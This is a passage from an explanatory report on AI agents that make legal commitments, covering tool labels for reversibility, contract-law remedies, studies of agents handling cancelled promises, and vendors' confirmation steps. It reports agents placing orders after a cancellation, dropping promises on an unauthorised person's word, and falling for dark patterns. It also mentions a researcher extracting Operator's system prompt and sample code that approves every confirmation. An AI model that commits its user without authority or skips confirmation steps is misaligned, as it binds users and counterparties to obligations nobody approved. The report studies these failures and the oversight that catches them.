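A label that changed from call to call could avoid this. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which sets out the work of a group that began in April 2026, lists such labels as an open question. The group is also discussing a draft proposal for checks that run before a tool does. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July 2026 version, mentions no change to the four hints. Developers can already attach their own labels to a tool, but ordinary clients won't act on a label they don't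 recognise.

### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tried a more detailed label. They sorted 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers by how far someone can reverse what the tool does:

| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | 333 |
| R1 | The user can restore the earlier state | 31 |
| R2 | A further step makes up for the change at a known, limited cost | 18 |
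| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 |

They then converted the protocol's hints into classes and compared them with these labels. A read-only tool became R0, and any other open-world tool became R4. Among the remaining tools, destructive ones became R3 and the rest R1. They found usable hints for 481 tools. For 118 of these (24.5%), the hints gave a different class from the registry, higher for 85 tools and lower for 33. No combination of hints produces R2, so none of the 13 R2 tools in the comparison could match.

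Some of these differences would change what a user sees. If a client required approval for tools at R2 or above, using the hints instead of the registry would remove the approval step for 20 tools and add it for 41 others.

These figures measure disagreement between the hints and the registry's labels, not errors in the hints, because the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance. To check the labels, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and classified 148. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for 6.

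This review is weak evidence about the registry's accuracy. The only reviewer, Sufi, is a coauthor, and he made 139 of the 148 ratings by approving AI suggestions in batches. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, although they are rare in the registry, so the match rate of about 51% doesn't carry over to all 536 tools.

The ratings matched 58 of 68 labels at the two ends of the scale, R0 and R4, but only 17 of 80 in between. Deciding whether a tool has no effect seems much easier than deciding how recoverable its effect is. Waghmare and Sufi trace some disagreements to assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which a tool's description often doesn't specify.

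In one of their experiments, which did not involve law, identical calls had different results. They typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari. Unsaved text in a rich editor, which allows formatting, came back in none of them. The registry labels closing a tab R3, but no single class fits all these cases.

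The classes also can't replace a label about obligations. The registry's rules put deliberately sending content to an outsider in R4, because nobody can make the recipient forget it, so "Thanks for the catalogue" and "Yes, we accept" are classed as equally irreversible.

### Where other schemes put a contract

Other researchers have sorted actions by their consequences in general. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 experts to classify what people do on their phones. Their classification has ten broad categories, including the user's intent, the effects on other people and whether the user can undo the action, but none is about obligations. The study predates most of today's agents and tested models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

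A purchase fits this scheme fairly well, as a transaction that changes the user's assets, but a promise does not. The scheme classifies a promise as communication and limits its effects on others to sharing information, exposing private data and changing how they see the user.

In one example that the researchers gave to the models, a user resigns by messaging their boss in an app that lets senders retract messages within two minutes.

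The example rates the message as having a significant impact but treats retracting it as a return to the initial state. If the boss has already read the message, deleting it from the chat may not withdraw the resignation.

The category closest to the problem of identical calls is "statefulness", which records whether an action's result depends on outside circumstances. It can mark click("OK") as dependent on context, but it doesn't show what the click does in a particular context.

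Zhang and colleagues also asked models to rate the overall impact of 209 recorded actions as minimal, moderate or significant. The best model matched the human rating 58% of the time, compared with 49% for always answering "moderate". The models often overrated harmless actions, and one rated clearing an empty calculator history as significant.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve classes of action for AI agents at banks and similar firms. The classes run from reading data (A1) to creating further agents (A12), and a firm lists which ones each agent may use. Only regulatory filing (A10) has "legal effect" in its description. Moving funds (A9) is a separate class, as are limited transactions (A8), such as blocking a card or making a trade that the firm can still cancel.

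Hsu and colleagues have no class for making a contract or a promise. An email that waives a customer's fee would count as external communication (A7), as would an email about new opening hours. If a bank allows A7 so that its agent can send notices, the agent can also send waivers unless another control stops it. Hsu and colleagues record context separately, including the agent's use case, customers and jurisdiction, but this context describes a whole deployment, so it can't distinguish a waiver from a notice sent by the same agent.

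*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because it labels each action together with the page on which it happens. Trained annotators explored 193 websites and marked 4,939 actions as safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions have significant or irreversible consequences that may affect others or carry legal, financial or ethical risks. That definition covers accepting a contract, but it also lists sending any email as an example.

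Obligations are generally neglected, but *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) and *Insuring Every Action* (2026) make obligations or binding effects explicit. *Insuring Every Action* classifies each action by whether it "binds a third party", and its examples include a commitment to a vendor and a filed legal document. But the examples also include an email recipient, and the classification is based on the tool's specification, not on what the agent writes, so send_message again gets the same result for every message.

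| Scheme | Where "Yes, we accept" falls | A harmless act with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Waghmare and Sufi's classes | R4, irreversible | Thanking a supplier |
| Zhang and colleagues' phone categories | Communication | Sending a greeting |
| Hsu and colleagues' financial classes | A7, external communication | Announcing new opening hours |
| WebGuard | High risk | Sending any other email |
| *Insuring Every Action* | Binds a third party | Sending any other email |

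A company could still use any of these labels to choose which actions to review more closely, but it would then need another way to find the commitments among them.

### Typed actions

Websites could reduce the problem by offering agents more specific tools. *Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should stop working through clicks, whose meaning depends on the page. Sites would instead offer typed actions, which are functions with named inputs, structured results and documented behaviour. Each action could also specify conditions that must hold before or after it runs, and include policy tags.

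An online booking service might offer close_notice(id), accept_terms(document, version) and start_trial(plan, price_after_trial, cancel_by). A simple rule could then let the agent close notices but not accept terms. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server can also respond to a call by requesting more information, so accept_terms could return the price and renewal date and wait for a reply.

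This solves the first row of the table of identical calls, because click("OK") becomes two different calls. It works less well for the others:

- **Earlier messages:** A supplier could offer accept_quote(quote_id), but an agent that still has email can accept by writing "Yes, please". The two firms could agree that only accept_quote counts, though a supplier that has never dealt with the buyer will not have agreed to this.
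- **Authority:** A price field lets the buyer's software enforce a $500 limit. It doesn't show whether the seller knows about the limit.
- **Time:** A condition can block a late cancellation, but only if someone has calculated the deadline correctly. The agent that overlooked Thanksgiving would have put the wrong date into the condition.
- **Governing law:** The call could name the law that applies, but someone would still have to know what that law requires.

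*Obligation-Producing Actions* presents a formal model in which a designer controls the whole setting and declares in advance which duties each typed action creates. For example, unlocking a door creates a duty to get it locked again, and locking it creates a duty to get the manager notified. Software can therefore work out the duties from the actions alone. For email, someone or something would first have to translate "Yes, please" into accept(offer), and a check on tool calls does not include that step.

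Jiang and colleagues report that their prototype covered more than ten websites and completed over 100 complex tasks. In the two tasks they describe in detail, the agent ranks hotels by their distance from museums and chooses furniture within a $1,000 budget. Neither task requires it to place an order, so they are better evidence for accurate planning than for recognising commitments.

They accept that typed actions won't cover the whole web at first, and that sites may have little reason to build them. They answer that outside developers can wrap a site's existing pages in typed actions. Such a wrapper could hide a commitment as well as reveal one. If the booking service adds a checkbox for an arbitration clause to its order page, a developer might update place_order to tick it so that the function keeps working. Agents would then accept the clause through a call that looks the same as before.

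How much each action does also matters. If a shop combines searching, filling the cart and paying in one function, the agent has no natural point to stop before the purchase. Jiang and colleagues leave for future work how much each action should include and how to express a user's consent as a condition.

### Reading the page and the thread

A check can also use the page or earlier messages along with the call. This approach is promising for contracts, because the objective test of assent depends on what the supplier could see, and the company's mail system usually holds most of that information.

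In the example of 1,000 messages, suppose reading the thread raises the detector's recall from 70% to 90% and lowers its false-alarm rate from 5% to 2%. The detector would then miss 5 commitments instead of 15 and stop 19 harmless messages instead of about 48. These figures are assumptions too, but WebGuard gives some idea of how well models use a page.

Without special training, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 found between 24% and 59% of the high-risk actions, depending on the model, the test set and whether the model saw a screenshot or a text outline of the page. Zheng and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on their labels. It found 83% to 90% of high-risk actions in three of the four test sets, but 67% on social and entertainment sites, which were absent from its training data. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall unacceptable for legal commitments,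 because it would miss one risky action in 20.

Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so these rates probably understate what current models can do. The rates also cover more than commitments, so a model that spots every account deletion but misses half of the contracts could still score well.

The models' mistakes show why the page alone may not be enough. The models tended to rate a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although on many sites it only opens the next page. In a US passport application, they flagged steps in the middle of the form, although nothing takes effect until the user presses "Submit". The annotators also could not always tell what a button would do from looking at it, and sometimes had to press it to find out.

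Other facts appear in neither the page nor the thread. An employee may have told the supplier by phone that the agent has no authority to buy. A framework agreement from three years ago may make any order by email binding. Giving the check access to call notes and contracts would help, as long as somebody recorded these facts there.

Even complete information does not always settle whether an agent has made a commitment. People who knew the whole exchange disagreed about whether BMW Toronto's chatbot had made a deal when it wrote "Let's lock in today at 3:30". No detector could have confidently labelled that message correctly, but one with access to the thread could have warned the dealership that the customer might take it as agreement.

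## Why commitments are hard to undo

When an AI agent overwrites a spreadsheet by mistake, someone can usually restore last night's copy. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for putting things back exactly as they were:

- A version history, or a copy made beforehand, records the earlier state in full.
- The principal can already put that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

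Suppose a company needs four desks of an unusual height. On Monday at 9:00 its AI agent emails a supplier to order 40 of them at the list price of €300 each. The supplier accepts at 11:00, so the company must now take 40 desks and pay €12,000.

The first condition holds because the mail system shows what each side had written before 11:00. The second fails because the company needs the supplier's agreement to end the contract, and the third failed when the supplier read the order.

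Deleting the sent email doesn't help, because the supplier still has its copy and the company loses evidence it may need. If the agent had written earlier in the exchange that the room seats four, that message would be the company's best defence. A US court can also penalise a party for destroying messages it should have kept for a lawsuit.

Even an exact restoration can do damage if people have since built on the change. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that an agent had edited and someone else had then edited again. Restoring the original file erased the later work in all eight cases. A more careful method that merged the changes kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph and left the file unchanged if the two edits overlapped. Cancelling an order for 40 desks can cause similar damage, because a colleague may have since hired a van for the delivery or agreed a discount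 on chairs that depends on buying all 40.

Some tools for supervising AI agents offer a rollback button. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype that marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, but cannot roll back other companies' applications. In a test with 37 people, TaskVM and a chat interface replayed the same outcomes, but people trusted TaskVM more and felt more able to recover from errors with it. A rollback button could therefore give users false confidence if it did not warn them about contracts. TaskVM's rollback window does warn users about effects it cannot compensate for automatically.

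The law offers several ways out of a commitment, but few of them are both free and entirely in the company's hands:

| Way out | When it is available | Who has to cooperate | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking an offer | Until the other side accepts | Nobody, in common-law countries | None |
| Consumer withdrawal | Usually 14 days in the EU | Nobody | Return postage, sometimes lost value |
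| UETA's error rule | Promptly after discovering the error | Nobody, unless the seller disputes it | Returning the goods unused |
| Mistake | After discovering the mistake | The counterparty or a court | Legal fees |
| Lack of authority | Until the principal approves the deal | The counterparty or a court | Legal fees |
| Negotiated release | While the commitment is open | The counterparty | Whatever the two sides agree |
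| Breach | At any time | Nobody | Damages |

### Revoking the order

The agent's email was an offer, so under common law the company could have revoked it at any time before 11:00. A revocation must reach the other side before they accept. In *Byrne v Van Tienhoven* (1880), a Cardiff firm posted an offer of tinplate to New York on 1 October and a letter withdrawing it on 8 October. The buyers accepted by telegram on 11 October, nine days before the second letter arrived, and the court held that the two sides had a contract.

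Email lets a company try to withdraw an order faster than post does, but it also lets the supplier accept faster. If the supplier also uses an AI agent, it might accept within seconds. In Germany, where offers are normally binding, the company could stop the order only with a message that reached the supplier before the offer or at the same time.

A company can also revoke an offer early enough to satisfy the law and still be held to it socially. For example, BMW Toronto withdrew its chatbot's offer by phone but later paid the offered price.

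### Fourteen days for consumers

Under Article 9 of the Consumer Rights Directive, consumers in the EU can often withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. The period for services starts when the parties make the contract, and the period for goods normally starts on delivery. The company that ordered desks does not have this right because it is not a consumer.

Suppose instead that a dentist's AI agent buys her a €600 camera for her holiday. Under the directive (EUR-Lex, 2022), she can withdraw by sending any clear statement before the withdrawal period ends, though she must be able to prove she sent it. Withdrawing ends both sides' obligations. The seller must refund the price and the cheapest standard delivery within 14 days, but can wait until the camera comes back or she proves she has posted it. She usually pays the return postage, and she must also pay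 for any loss in value caused by handling the camera more than was needed to check it.

Two other rules help when an agent leaves extras in the cart. If the agent bought a warranty along with the camera, withdrawing from the camera purchase normally ends the warranty too. If the seller added an extra charge through a pre-ticked box, the dentist can get that money back even if she keeps the camera.

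The right to withdraw has many exceptions. Several cover things people are likely to ask an AI agent to buy, such as hotel rooms, hire cars and catering for a set date, food that spoils quickly, and goods made to the buyer's specifications.

The buyer of a download loses the right to withdraw once the download starts if she expressly agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged that she would lose the right, and the seller confirmed this. An AI agent can tick the box giving that agreement and acknowledgement while placing the order, so the right may be gone before its user knows about the purchase. She could argue that the agent's tick was not her own express consent, but the articles on withdrawal don't address that question.

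A customer who withdraws from a service contract may owe part of the price. If she asked for a one-year, €365 service to start at once and withdrew after ten days, she would owe about €10.

Withdrawing has also become easier. Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* notes that consumers often had to search for forms or write emails. According to De Smedt's *New EU Rules on Withdrawing from Online Contracts*, traders who sell through websites or apps have had to provide an online withdrawal function since 19 June 2026. The amending directive, reproduced by EU Monitor, requires the function to be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. An AI agent can use this function as easily as a person can. But if it does so by mistake, it ends a contract its user wanted, and the seller does not have to offer the same price again.

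### Errors in dealing with a machine

American consumers have no general right to change their minds about online purchases. They do have a narrower rule for errors, in section 10 of UETA, the model statute on electronic transactions that most states have adopted. Under the version in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, an individual can escape the effect of an error that he or she made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if all of these are true:

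- The other side's program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- On learning of the error, the individual promptly reports it and says that he or she did not intend to be bound.
- The individual takes reasonable steps to return whatever arrived, or to destroy it if told to.
- The individual has not used it or benefited from it.

If someone types 100 instead of 10 on an automated order page, the shop's computer may ship the goods before anyone notices. This rule doesn't apply if the shop adds a confirmation screen, which the drafters wanted to encourage.

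It is much less clear whether the rule helps someone whose own AI agent makes the error. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, imagine a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They argue that section 10 lets the customer reverse the purchase if the agent gave her no means to prevent or correct the error. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the section similarly. Both note that a company cannot remove this protection through its terms.

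The wording makes their reading hard to defend. The mug buyer's agent acts for her, so it is not the agent of "another person". The drafters' commentary also says that the rule covers only errors made by individuals and that an error by an electronic agent counts as a system error.

The buyer could reply that the shopping agent belongs to the company that hosts it. This argument is stronger if she typed "100 mugs" by mistake than if she typed "one mug" and the agent ordered 100. But section 10 deals with messages between the parties to a transaction, and the host is not a party to the sale. Applying section 10 to the host's agent would also make the mug seller bear the loss from software it did not choose, even if the seller had shown the agent a confirmation page.

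Another part of section 10 does cover machine errors. If two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, the party that followed it can cancel the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. The commentary's example is a buyer's system that changes an order for 100 widgets to 1,000. The desk company and its supplier could agree that both will check a quantity code on every order. If the company's system sent a correct code for four desks and the supplier never compared it with the 40 in the order, the company could cancel. Without such an agreement, the company has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

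### Mistake and *Quoine v. B2C2*

A mistake by one side rarely undoes a contract. Under the American test, as Stern and Greenwood summarise it, the mistaken party can undo the contract only if the mistake concerns a basic assumption behind it and has a material effect that harms them, and if they do not bear the risk of the mistake. In addition, either the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

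In their example, an AI agent books a hotel in Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel normally has no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the agent had added a note that the guest was coming for a conference in Texas. The desk supplier is in the same position, because companies often buy 40 desks. If the agent's email had said the desks were for a room that seats four, the supplier should have asked whether the order was correct.

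When programs make the contract, a court also has to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, considered this in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about cryptocurrency trades made in April 2017. According to the judgment, the exchange operator Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Quoine placed most of the orders that kept its market supplied, so without those prices the list of available orders thinned out. The platform then wrongly calculated that two customers could not repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

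The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software offered ether at 10 bitcoins each when it had too little market data. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a completed order as "irreversible". B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Singapore recognises two kinds of one-sided mistake:

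| | At common law | In equity |
|---|---|---|
| What the other side must have known | It actually knew of the mistake | It knew, or a reasonable person in its position would have |
| Bad conduct required | No | Yes, such as taking unfair advantage |
| Effect | There was never a contract | The mistaken side can cancel the contract |

Maxime Boonen, the director, had written almost all of B2C2's software. The majority asked whether he knew or should have known that only someone acting by mistake would ever accept the 10-bitcoin price, and whether he had set the price to exploit such a mistake. It accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect the firm if something unexpected happened. It also held that the customers had been wrong about how the platform would work, not about a term of their contracts. Quoine therefore had no right to cancel.

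Judge Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He thought the court should ask what a trader who knew the circumstances would have realised on seeing the trades. Boonen wrote to Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades, because the error was obvious and nobody had suggested that reversing them would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

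*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* takes up the harder case of a non-deterministic system, such as a language model. Part of the majority's test could still apply, because the majority also considered what the person running the program learned before the contract was made. If a seller's staff notice that their AI agent is accepting absurd prices and leave it running, a court could hold that knowledge against the seller. If nobody looks until the next morning, the majority's test offers the buyer little help. Mance's approach would protect the buyer better, since it doesn't require anyone to have been watching the agent.

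Neither approach helps the company with the desks, because €300 was the supplier's normal price. The company could still argue that its agent had no authority to order 40 desks, but that argument is weak if courts treat the agent as the company's tool, and it fails if the company keeps the desks.

### Paying to get out

The company's remaining choices are to ask the supplier for a release or to break the contract and pay damages. The damages it would owe strongly affect how much the supplier can charge for a release.

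Damages for breach normally aim to put the supplier where it would have been if the company had kept its word. A simple formula is:

D = P − (C − S) − V

P is the price, C is the full cost of filling the order, S is what the supplier has already spent, and V is what it can recover by reusing or selling the materials or desks. The supplier therefore saves C − S by stopping. The formula assumes that the supplier could have filled this order along with those of its other customers. If the cancellation lets it take an order that it would otherwise have turned down, the company owes less.

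Suppose the 40 desks cost the supplier €9,000 to make. The company's bill grows as the supplier relies on the order:

| When the company backs out | What the supplier has done | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:20 | Not yet answered | Nothing, if the company revokes |
| Monday, 11:05 | Accepted, but spent nothing | €3,000 |
| Wednesday | Bought wood for €4,000, which it can reuse for €3,500 | €3,500 |
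| The next Monday | Spent €7,000 on parts worth €2,000 to anyone else | €8,000 |
| Three weeks later | Finished desks that it can sell for €3,000 | €9,000 |
| After delivery, if the company keeps the desks | Performed in full | €12,000 |

On Monday morning, the supplier might release the company without charge to keep its goodwill, or agree to make four desks instead. Three weeks later, it has little reason to be generous. Even then, courts usually reduce damages for losses that the supplier could reasonably have avoided.

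A counterparty can sometimes perform a contract despite a cancellation and claim the full price. In *White and Carter v McGregor* (1961), the sales manager of a Scottish garage signed a three-year advertising contract, and the garage wrote to cancel it the same day. The advertising firm displayed the advertisements for three years anyway and sued for the full price. The House of Lords allowed the claim by three votes to two. The firm could perform without the garage's help, unlike a supplier that needs someone to accept delivery. A company whose AI agent buys online advertising could face the same problem.

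The company also needs any release to be binding. While each side still owes the other something, an agreement to cancel the deal is binding because each gives up a right. Once the supplier has delivered, an English court might not enforce its promise to waive the bill if the company gives nothing in return. Putting the promise in a formal deed avoids this problem. Only a judge can excuse some missed court deadlines, even if the opponent agrees to overlook the delay.

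### Apology and compensation

A supplier that has released the company from a commitment may still feel badly treated. The company can apologise, explain what happened and offer compensation.

By apologizing, the buyer acknowledges that the supplier was entitled to rely on the order. Explaining the mistake, for example with "our AI agent ordered 40 desks instead of four", makes clear that nobody meant to mislead the supplier. But it also gives the supplier a reason to doubt the agent's next order, and the supplier may start asking for a phone call or payment in advance. Compensation covers losses that would be too expensive to sue over, such as an afternoon spent rearranging the workshop.

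Money seems to matter more than wording in an apology. In a field experiment with about 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late, Basil Halperin and colleagues found that the best apology included a coupon for a future trip. Repeated apologies could be worse than none. Business suppliers may react differently from Uber customers, but the result is a reason to be careful about AI agents that apologise readily and keep making the same mistake.

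An agent can make a new commitment while apologising. If it writes "Sorry about the mix-up, we'll still take 20", the supplier can accept that as a new offer.

Some effects remain even after a good apology and full payment. The supplier may have promised its staff overtime or turned away a regular customer who has since found another workshop. The supplier also remembers what happened, so Waghmare and Sufi's third condition is still not met.

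### Who may release an AI agent's promise

A release counts only if it comes from the creditor or someone who can act for the creditor. If the supplier's delivery driver says "Don't worry about the invoice", the company normally still owes the money. An AI agent inside a company faces a similar question of who has the authority when several people give it instructions.

Wei and colleagues tested how agents handle cancellations in a simulated workplace chat. In one task, a colleague, here called Alice, asks the assistant to order 12 monitor arms once a quote arrives, and the assistant promises to do so. Later, someone tries to cancel the request. It may be Alice, her manager, a colleague she has chosen to decide for her, another colleague or a bot. Some cancel directly, while others hint at it, report that Alice has cancelled, or claim the task is impossible. In some episodes, Alice cancels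 and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead after all.

The researchers created 1,440 episodes by combining 15 such situations with eight tasks, three wordings, two conversation lengths, and prompts with or without a policy on who may cancel. They used the episodes from two of the tasks to tune the test and scored six models on the other 1,080.

An agent can make two opposite errors. It can carry out a promise after the creditor has released it, which Wei and colleagues call override, or it can drop a promise on the word of someone who has no right to release it. In the monitor-arm task, an override turns a cancelled request from Alice into a real order that her employer may have to pay for. Without a policy in the prompt, the rates were:

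| Model | Carried out after the creditor's direct cancellation | Dropped on an unauthorised person's word or hint | Dropped although nobody cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 18% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 39% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 17% |

The middle column combines results for direct cancellations and hints, from both colleagues and bots. When a colleague cancelled directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. GPT-6.1 Sol was much more careful when the cancellation was only hinted at or came from a bot, and usually checked with the creditor first.

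The last column is needed to interpret the others. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them, so it was mostly forgetting them rather than obeying the cancellation. A flaw in the test also inflated some rates. One task asked the agent to post an announcement without supplying the text. Several models reasonably asked for the text and never posted anything, which accounts for all of GPT-6.1 Sol's 17%.

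Most models also obeyed a colleague who revived a request that the creditor had cancelled. Five did so in 67% to 100% of runs, but GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

Rank influenced the models too. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 86% of runs after a hint from the creditor's manager and in 22% after a colleague's hint. When the prompt has no policy, Wei and colleagues don't count dropping the promise after the manager's hint as an error, because companies differ on whether a manager may cancel a subordinate's request.

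### Why one fix does not cure both errors

The two errors have different causes. When Qwen3.5-9B overrode a cancellation, it had often acknowledged the cancellation a few turns earlier with a message such as "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday". It failed to track whether its promise still applied. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol did track this, but treated a direct request from almost anyone as decisive.

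Wei and colleagues gave the models different pieces of missing information to see which error each one fixed:

- **The rule:** A sentence explaining that only the creditor, or someone the creditor names, can release a promise reduced Qwen3.8-27B's unauthorised releases from 64% to 37%. Qwen3.5-9B's overrides, counting cancellations by the creditor or a chosen delegate, went from 67% to 72%.
- **The creditor's name:** A note showing each open promise and its creditor reduced unauthorised releases further, to 10% for Qwen3.8-27B and none for GPT-6.1 Sol. But Gemma's overrides rose from 53% to 74%, because the note still listed the promise as open after the creditor had cancelled it.
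- **The status:** Adding whether the creditor had released the promise reduced Gemma's overrides from 74% to 32% and GPT-6 Luna's from 37% to 3%.

Letting the smaller models reason before they answered had mixed effects. Gemma's overrides fell from 53% to 9%, but its unauthorised releases rose when there was no policy.

A real assistant has no researcher to keep its notes accurate, so Wei and colleagues had five of the models maintain their own commitment ledgers. They left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it had not made the override error. For each promise, the model recorded the creditor, the task, the current status and who had changed it. The software showed the model its ledger after every message.

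The ledger nearly eliminated overrides in four models. Qwen3.5-9B's override rate fell from 67% to 6% and Gemma's from 53% to 4%. Llama recorded releases correctly in 97% of runs but often did not follow its own entries, and its rate fell only from 32% to 24%.

Without a policy, however, the models also recorded, in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs, releases by people who had no right to give them. The agents then followed these entries, so unauthorised releases increased.

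The models did best with both the ledger and a paragraph on who may cancel:

| Model | Correct with neither | Correct with policy only | Correct with ledger only | Correct with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |

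The scoring was strict because in some situations the agent also had to tell the creditor why it had dropped the task. Only GPT-6 Luna's gain over the policy alone was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The chats were scripted, and only the creditor answered the agent's questions.

A company could use a similar ledger for promises to outsiders. For the desk order, the ledger would list the supplier as the creditor and the €12,000 as open until someone entitled to speak for the supplier releases the company. Marking the entry "released" would not bind the supplier, so the company should keep the message granting the release.

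## Checks before a commitment is made

The company whose AI agent ordered 40 desks instead of four had two hours to revoke the order, and only if somebody noticed it in time. Stopping the email before the agent sent it would have been safer. Four kinds of check could do this or limit the damage:

| Check | What it sees | When it acts | What it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation step | Whatever the agent shows a person | Before the last click | Commitments the person recognises | Attention |
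| State check | The user's instruction, the page and earlier pages | Before each action | Extras and consents nobody asked for | More model calls and clicks |
| Authority check | Approvals and the facts behind them | As the act takes effect | Withdrawn or mismatched approvals | Complete, up-to-date records |
| Visible limit | Whatever the company tells the counterparty | Before the counterparty relies on the deal | Deals beyond the limit | A weaker bargaining position |

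Companies already widely use confirmation steps. The state and authority checks below are mostly research prototypes. Visible limits range from a simple notice in a chat window to new technical standards.

### What the vendors' agents ask about

A confirmation step requires a person to approve an action before the AI agent carries it out. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all built confirmation steps into agents that operate a browser or a whole computer, but for different actions.

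Google's rules are the most explicit about legal commitments. Its developer guide, *Computer use*, describes a safety system that can allow an action, block it or require confirmation. One of the system's seven categories covers terms of service and legally binding contracts. Others cover payments, new accounts, cookie banners, and emails or chat messages. The guide also suggests instructing the model to complete the entire form or message but stop before pressing "Submit" or "Send".

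Developers can weaken these protections. Google lets them switch off some categories, and their own code has to ask the user for confirmation. The guide's sample code for this step prints the reason for the pause and then continues as if the user had agreed. The sample is a placeholder, but a developer who copied it unchanged would have a confirmation step that approves every request without asking the user.

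Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for the company's browser agent: Claude can ask the user before it acts, check its own actions and ask only when needed, or skip approvals. The second mode is the default in the newer version of the side panel. In the older version, a user who chooses manual approval approves a plan before anyone has seen the terms on the pages Claude will visit.

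In every mode, Anthropic prohibits Claude from making purchases and creating accounts, and requires permission before Claude grants authorisations or enters sensitive information. Neither the list of prohibited actions nor the list of actions requiring permission mentions terms of service, contracts or messages. However, Anthropic's guide advises users to watch closely, or switch to manual approval, when Claude sends messages in their name.

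Claude in Chrome should therefore refuse to open the dental practice's account with the booking service. But in the default mode it might accept changed terms at log-in or write "Yes, we accept" to a supplier, unless its own check stopped it. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* says this check has access to the latest screenshot. That would show a pop-up with new terms, but might not show an offer further up an email thread. Anthropic's *Computer use* gave developers stricter advice in September 2025, telling them to have a person confirm any task that requires consent, such as "agreeing to terms of service".

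OpenAI's early browser agent, Operator, had a broader rule. It had to ask before the final step of any task with "external side effects", including purchases, appointments and messages, but not before intermediate steps such as adding goods to a cart. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes these instructions, which a security researcher extracted from Operator in early 2025. In May 2025, OpenAI stated the same aim for purchases and emails in its safety report on a newer Operator. OpenAI also describes controls for the more recent GPT-6 Astra that govern when a person must confirm a consequential action, according to Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision*.

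| Act | Google's developer tool, 2026 | Claude in Chrome, 2026 | Operator, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting terms of service | Named | Not named | Not named, but a side effect |
| Agreeing to another contract | Named | Not named | Not named, but a side effect |
| Creating an account | Named | Prohibited | Named, as managing accounts |
| Buying something | Named | Prohibited | Named |
| Messaging a third party | Named | Advice to users only | Named |
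| Submitting an application | "Submit" is an example of a last step | Not named | Not named, but a side effect |

All of these rules apply to an action the agent is about to take. They don't cover cases where a cancellation date passes without a tool call, or where a customer-service chatbot promises a refund in an ordinary reply.

### Whether people catch what the agent misses

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested people and AI agents on 16 imitation websites, each with one dark pattern. In the first phase, six agents worked alone. Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent stopped to ask the user questions, but the other four, which were general models connected to a browser, did not.

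In the second phase, 22 people each did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could pause a recording. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns. Each rate below is based on about 11 people.

| Trap | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people overseeing Operator |
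|---|---|---|
| Clause on data sharing deep in a box of terms | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Subscription that requires sharing data with partners | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Account registration before commenting | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Pre-ticked consent to advertising | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded consent box | 45.5% | 81.8% |
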